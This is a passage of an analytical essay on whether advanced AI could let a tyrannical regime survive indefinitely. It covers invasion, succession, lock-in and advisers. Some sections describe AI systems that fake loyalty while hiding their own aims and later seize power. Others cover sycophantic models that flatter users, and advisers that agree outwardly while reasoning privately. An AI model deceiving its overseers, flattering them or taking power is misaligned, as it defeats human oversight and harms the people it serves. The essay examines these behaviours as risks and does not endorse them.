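AI would not remove the danger of invasion for a regime with rivals of similar strength, because they would have AI too. Automated armies could even make those rivals more willing to invade, since they would be risking machines instead of soldiers. A ruler who was secure at home could still lose power by attacking the wrong neighbour, as Hitler, Pol Pot and Amin did.

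Secure deterrence would change this. No foreign army has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state, and neither Venezuela nor Iran had nuclear weapons when the United States attacked. But nuclear weapons do not protect a ruler from his own officials, and they did not save the Soviet regime, which broke up from within. Loyal AI would protect him from his officials, though it would help much less against foreign armies if his rivals had it too. A regime with both nuclear weapons and loyal AI would be safe from nearly everything that has brought down earlier ones. AI might undermine deterrence, however, if it helped one side to find the other's missiles or to disable the networks that launch them.

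War would also stop being a threat if one country dominated the rest. Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of competitors and contribute more to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years. A successful coup in the leading country, which Forethought takes to be the United States now and possibly China later, could then give the coup's leaders effective control of the world. Unlike the merger of governments that Caplan feared, this route would not require anyone's consent.

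A regime that dominated the world would face a weaker threat of coups and revolts as well as war. Hun Sen fled from Pol Pot to Vietnam, and Libya's rebels relied on NATO. Under a single world power, defectors would have no foreign refuge, rebels would have no foreign sponsor, and no independent supplier could withhold chips. Most of these causes would disappear together, whereas the table's hazard rates assume that AI removes them one at a time.

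Rivals would probably see this coming. Governments facing permanent subjection would have a better reason to strike early than Hitler had in 1939. They would also have obvious targets, because AI on this scale depends on large data centres that are hard to hide or move. Azizi reports that Mohsen Rezaei, who runs Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned in November 2026 that the data centres being built in the Gulf states would be legitimate targets if the war resumed. A regime trying to dominate the world might be in the most danger in the last years before it succeeded.

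### The ruler's own machines as a threat

All this assumes that the systems are loyal to the ruler. Forethought considers the possibility that their developers try to make them loyal and fail without realising it, because the systems behave well for as long as that suits their own aims. A coup that relied on such systems could succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

Even a small risk that the AI systems would turn on the ruler would matter a great deal to a regime that had reduced its other risks. If AI cut those other risks to 0.7 per cent a year but this new risk added 1 per cent, the total would be 1.7 per cent a year. The regime's average lifetime would fall from about 140 years to 59, and its chance of lasting a century would fall from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. The AI systems would then be the most likely cause of the regime's end. Nobody knows how large the risk from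 AI systems would really be. It could be close to zero, or so high that the regime lasted only a few years.

An AI revolt would also give less warning than a mutiny. Soldiers desert one by one, so a ruler can see it happening and respond, but copies of the same model would probably turn together. A system with hidden aims would also have reason to wait until it could win. The yearly risk would therefore vary, and it might jump each time the ruler installed a more capable model whose loyalty was untested.

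He could avoid those jumps by refusing to upgrade, but then he would fall behind any rival that kept upgrading. This resembles Caplan's totalitarian dilemma, which would also last only while the regime had rivals. A ruler without rivals could keep the systems he trusted indefinitely, if he was right to trust them.

If the AI systems securing a regime seized power themselves, the regime would end, but its victims might gain nothing. Most Cambodians were better off after Vietnam overthrew Pol Pot, partly because the new government needed them to grow rice and rebuild the towns. AI systems running a fully automated state might have no such need for its people.

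## The ruler's death, misjudgement and moderation if AI secured a regime

Loyal machines could protect a ruler from officers, crowds and perhaps foreign armies, but he would still grow old, make mistakes and change his mind. After Stalin died, his successors emptied most of the Soviet camps. Mao gave up the Great Leap once it had wrecked the harvest, and Hitler's misjudgement of the Soviet Union helped destroy him. AI might also make death, misjudgement and moderation less likely to end a regime's killing, though some proposed methods need technology that does not exist.

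### Ways round a ruler's death

Rulers have long tried to live longer, with little success. 80,000 Hours lists Chinese emperors who took immortality elixirs, some of them probably toxic, and Kim Il-sung, who funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on longevity research, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

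A treatment that stopped ageing would not make a ruler immortal. In rich countries roughly one thirty-year-old in a thousand dies each year, and someone who kept that death rate would live about 1,000 years on average. Such a long life would probably prolong the killing more than the regime. Most regimes survive a ruler's death anyway, but persecution eased in the Soviet Union in 1953 and in China in 1976 because Stalin and Mao had died.

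A ruler could also leave an AI system in charge. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest technical case that this could work. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of aims almost perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those aims for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

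In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a dominant power that writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. The power gives the AGI authority over the police and the army, whose own machines refuse to break the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

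The file itself is easy to preserve. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an error at a given point, and that errors in different copies are unrelated. With three copies, a yearly comparison restores the right version unless two of them fail at the same point. The chance of that is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. With seven copies, four would have to fail, and the chance is about one in thirty billion. No human institution copies its founder's aims this well. Mao's chosen successor, for example, lost the leadership within five years of Mao's death.

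The argument assumes that the system has the ruler's aims to begin with, but giving it those aims is the hard part. If the training goes slightly wrong, careful copying preserves the mistake. The aims must also give usable answers in situations the ruler never imagined. Reloading the original system helps only if it understood him well enough to extend his views correctly.

In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trains an AGI to imitate him closely, so that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could be a copy of him. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Stalin wanted power for himself and killed men who shared his ideology, so his copies might each want to be in charge, and each would know how the others treated rivals. A tyrant would probably be safer with AI systems trained to serve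 him than with systems that resembled him.

A ruler could instead choose his heirs more carefully. 80,000 Hours notes that better lie detection could help a regime exclude anyone who was not a true believer. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose personality tests and genetic screening to keep cruel people out of power, but warn that a regime could misuse these methods to select against rebelliousness by calling it "antisocial". Genes account for only about 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality, so a ruler who chose an heir's genes would still be uncertain how the heir would turn out. He would have more control over an AI successor, whose preferences its developers could in principle choose.

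| Way round succession | What it needs | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A much longer life | A treatment that stops or greatly slows ageing | No such treatment exists |
| A digital copy of the ruler | A scan of his whole brain and a computer model that behaves like it | Nobody has done this for a human being |
| AI that carries on his aims | AI able to run a state, and a reliable way to give it fixed aims | AI is improving fast, but methods of instilling aims are unreliable |
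| Screening of human heirs | Tests that a clever liar cannot beat | People can beat existing interviews, questionnaires and lie detectors |
| Designed human heirs | Control over a child's adult personality | Parents can select embryos, but with little power over character |

A ruler might not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can secure their power for ten years use that time to find a way to secure it for twenty more, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He adds that longer lives would strengthen their motive, since even leaders who cared about no cause beyond their own lifetimes could enjoy power for centuries.

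Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from stage to stage. If the risk were 20 per cent in the first stage and halved at each later one, about 65 per cent of such regimes would never fall. If it stayed at 20 per cent, every regime would eventually fall, but about one in nine would survive ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. Historical evidence only partly supports a falling risk. Revolutionary regimes seem to become more secure after their first decade or so, but the Soviet Union collapsed after 74 years.

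The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an AI-secured regime could last forever. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he replies to MacAskill's earlier work that a power with stable values would have to take over everywhere, which seems possible only if a single AI project suddenly left all others behind. He considers that unlikely. MacAskill's later Forethought essay describes a route without world conquest, in which technology makes defence much easier than attack and several powers could each keep their own territory indefinitely. Hanson's objection is also weaker against a tyranny lasting a century or two in one country, which would still matter a great deal to the people in it.

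### Would AI advisers tell a ruler the truth?

People hide the truth from a dictator because they fear for their families and careers, and an AI system has neither. A ruler with satellite images of every field would not have to rely on harvest figures invented by local officials. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast so much better than people do that leaders would rarely lose power through a mistake.

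Current models have a different weakness called sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It comes largely from training, because developers reward answers that people rate highly and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

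Later that year Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues tested eleven leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers better and trusted them more.

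Those participants were ordinary people with nothing to gain from being misled. A dictator can also punish the engineers who train his AI adviser, so they have a strong reason to make it agree with him.

A ruler who understood this could tell his engineers to reward accuracy. Events soon show which forecasts of harvests, fuel stocks or troop movements were right, so he could score each system and keep the most accurate. Scoring works badly for some of the questions that matter most to his survival. If the adviser calls a minister a traitor and the ruler has him shot, nobody will learn whether the minister would have stayed loyal. Nor will anyone learn whether the ruler would have won a war that he avoided on the adviser's recommendation.

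Another problem for fanatical rulers is that they want their beliefs confirmed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes how past regimes partly escaped this problem by leaving some experts free to follow the evidence, as the Nazis did with the V-2 rocket and the Soviets with nuclear weapons. AI systems might similarly learn to agree with their ruler in conversation while privately reasoning from the facts. That would keep the regime competitive, but it would also give the ruler's most important adviser practice at deceiving him.

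Good information would have changed some past decisions and not others. In August 1941 Halder noted that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. An accurate count before the invasion might have deterred Hitler. But he had gone to war in 1939 against poor odds because he expected them to get worse, so better figures might only have led him to prepare more before attacking. Pol Pot needed no secret information to know that Vietnam's army was far stronger than his own. ISIS, the jihadist group that seized parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because of a prophecy that a final battle would take place there.

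Truthful advisers could therefore reduce the number of deaths or increase it. They might have prevented much of the Great Leap famine, although Mao pressed on in 1959 even when he knew people were starving. But they might also have kept Nazi Germany from the mistakes that led to its defeat before it could carry out the rest of its plans for eastern Europe.

### Why rulers stop, and which reasons would remain

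A regime may stop killing because the killing harms it too much, because the killing has achieved its purpose, or because the ruler or his heirs have changed their minds.

Most of the limits on past mass killing came from regimes' need for people. Germany ran short of troops, Stalin's police fell behind with their cases, and Mao ran short of food for the workers in his cities. Automated guards, farms and factories would remove most of these limits. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. In such an economy, a government would lose little income by killing its people.

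But it would also gain little, because abundance removes some of the reasons for killing. The Hunger Plan rested on the belief that Germany could eat only if Soviet cities starved, and Stalin took Ukraine's grain partly to pay for industry. A state that could easily feed everyone would not face such choices. If killing people and sparing them both take almost no effort or resources, the outcome depends on what the ruler wants. Althaus similarly argues that once nobody needs a job, people will argue less about how to create jobs or lower prices and more about ultimate values, on which they may be unable to compromise.

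A regime can stop killing once it has achieved its aim, whatever technology it has. Indonesia's army stopped while most communists were still alive because it had already destroyed their party. Good surveillance might let an army destroy such a party with fewer deaths, or it might help the army find and kill all the survivors too. A regime whose list of enemies keeps growing, as Nazi Germany's did, never reaches a point where its aim is achieved.

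Changes of mind look much less likely. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people must answer their critics, whereas a dictator need never hear an opposing view. A flattering AI adviser would isolate him further. MacAskill also imagines people altering their own minds so that no evidence could shake a favoured belief, although nobody can do this yet. Time to think may not help either, since *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that fanatics may sincerely believe it good to make wrongdoers suffer.

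Heirs changed course more often than rulers did. The thaw of 1953 happened because several people who had feared Stalin outlived him and could give orders to the police and the army. An AI-secured regime might have no such people. If the ruler governed through machines, he would have few colleagues who feared him, and they might not be able to command anything after his death. If he left the state to an AI system that pursued his aims, nobody would inherit the power to change course.

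If five people shared control of the AI, any of them might fear becoming the next victim, as Molotov and Mikoyan did, and a majority might be able to act on that fear. The chance of moderation therefore depends heavily on whether one person or several can command the AI.

### A ruler with nothing to fear

Security might make a ruler less violent. Many purges began with a leader's fear of rivals, as van der Maat's evidence on coups and Pol Pot's massacres in the Eastern Zone suggest, and a ruler with loyal machines would have less to fear. MacAskill goes further and suggests that a dictator who could design his subjects to support him would not need to watch or terrorise them at all. (It is hard to call this good news for the subjects.)

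Security might not moderate a ruler, because the fears behind the worst purges were largely imaginary. Stalin began the Great Terror in 1937 despite his power and the absence of any organised challenge. A suspicious ruler with an automated army might suspect his engineers instead. There would be far fewer engineers than there were kulaks, though, so a purge of them might kill fewer people.

Althaus and Baumann worry about a different kind of ruler, one with strong "dark tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in others' pain). They argue that such people often rise to power, especially during revolutions, when anyone reluctant to betray or kill is at a disadvantage. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. According to Albert Speer, Hitler loved a film of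 the hanging of the July 1944 plotters and had it shown repeatedly, though Speer is an unreliable witness on many subjects.

Althaus and Baumann write that if a ruler like this had loyal AI and an uploaded mind, nobody would be left to restrain his sadism. This assumes that he is a sadist, and diagnosing dead dictators is unreliable. They acknowledge that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and they think ideologies have probably mattered more than individual personalities. Most of the twentieth century's victims died of hunger, overwork or shooting in campaigns that served some further purpose, so a ruler's pleasure in suffering explains few of the deaths.

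Cruelty for its own sake does not require sadism, because many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a six-country survey in which some respondents agreed that if hell did not exist we should create it to punish evil people forever, separately chose "forever" as the right length for their unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. Those who gave all three answers made up 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

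These figures probably overstate how many people would do such a thing. Respondents came from online panels, and only 1,084 of the 3,082 passed the checks for inclusion. Answering a survey question about hell also requires no sacrifice. But a ruler with advanced AI could act on the same opinion while sacrificing little, and such a ruler is a realistic possibility if even a small share of people meant their answers.

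### Does a short past make lasting cruelty unlikely?

MacAskill's essay responds to a common view that the effects of present actions "wash out" over a long enough time. Applied to tyranny, the argument is that the cruellest regimes ended within a few years because of something in extreme cruelty itself. A future malevolent ruler's cruelty would therefore probably not last either, so the possibility of lasting extreme cruelty deserves little weight.

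The reply is that outside forces and rulers' deaths ended past cruelty, and AI may remove both checks. Althaus and Baumann do not discuss how long past regimes lasted, but they describe a dictator with nobody left to restrain him, a case in which both checks are gone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* comes closer to the full reply, arguing that internal protest overthrew none of the most fanatical regimes and that AI could make such regimes permanent.

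The cruellest regimes' mass killing ended quickly, but the regimes themselves did not always do so, and other kinds of cruelty can last much longer. Mass killing tends to be short partly because it runs out of victims, and even the Khmer Rouge could not have kept up their pace for decades. Imprisonment, forced labour and torture have no such limit, and North Korea has kept its political prison camps for more than half a century. Short bursts of killing are therefore poor evidence of how long a regime could sustain cruelty that keeps its victims alive, the kind Althaus and Baumann's sadistic dictator would want.

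Extreme cruelty sometimes brings about its own end. Hitler's and Pol Pot's aims led them to attack stronger enemies, and AI would not remove that danger while rivals existed. But Stalin's stroke had nothing to do with his cruelty. His successors ended the terror because they feared another purge, and they could do so only because they were alive and in command when he died.

The reply exaggerates how often outsiders or the ruler's death ended the killing. In most of Conley and Hazlett's episodes, nobody defeated the killers, and Stalin and Mao each reduced the killing when no one could have forced them to. AI would not always have removed their practical reasons for doing so, and killers who had achieved their aims would still have stopped. So the reply is strongest for a ruler who wants suffering for its own sake or whose aims have no end. Nazi Germany comes closest to this among the regimes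 described here, but most mass killers were not like that.

Rare cases can still make up most of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cruelty under a malevolent ruler lasts four years in 95 per cent of cases, as it did in Cambodia, and 1,000 years in the other 5 per cent because AI has removed everything that would have ended it. The average is then about 54 years, and the rare cases account for more than nine-tenths of it. If their probability were one in 10,000, they would add only about five weeks to the average, and we could reasonably ignore them. The argument therefore depends on that probability, which we cannot estimate from how briefly past regimes lasted, because none of them had such AI.

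A better reason to give lasting tyranny little weight is that it requires several unlikely steps, including domination of much of the world. In a highly simplified calculation, 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a regime completing them all below 1 per cent. MacAskill is more worried and thinks it reasonably likely that one power will dominate the world in the decades after AGI, though that power might not be cruel.

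A regime can remain cruel for decades in one country without dominating the world. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and passed power on twice, although its rulers had ordinary lifespans and relied on human guards and informers. It has had nuclear weapons to deter invasion for only the last two decades.
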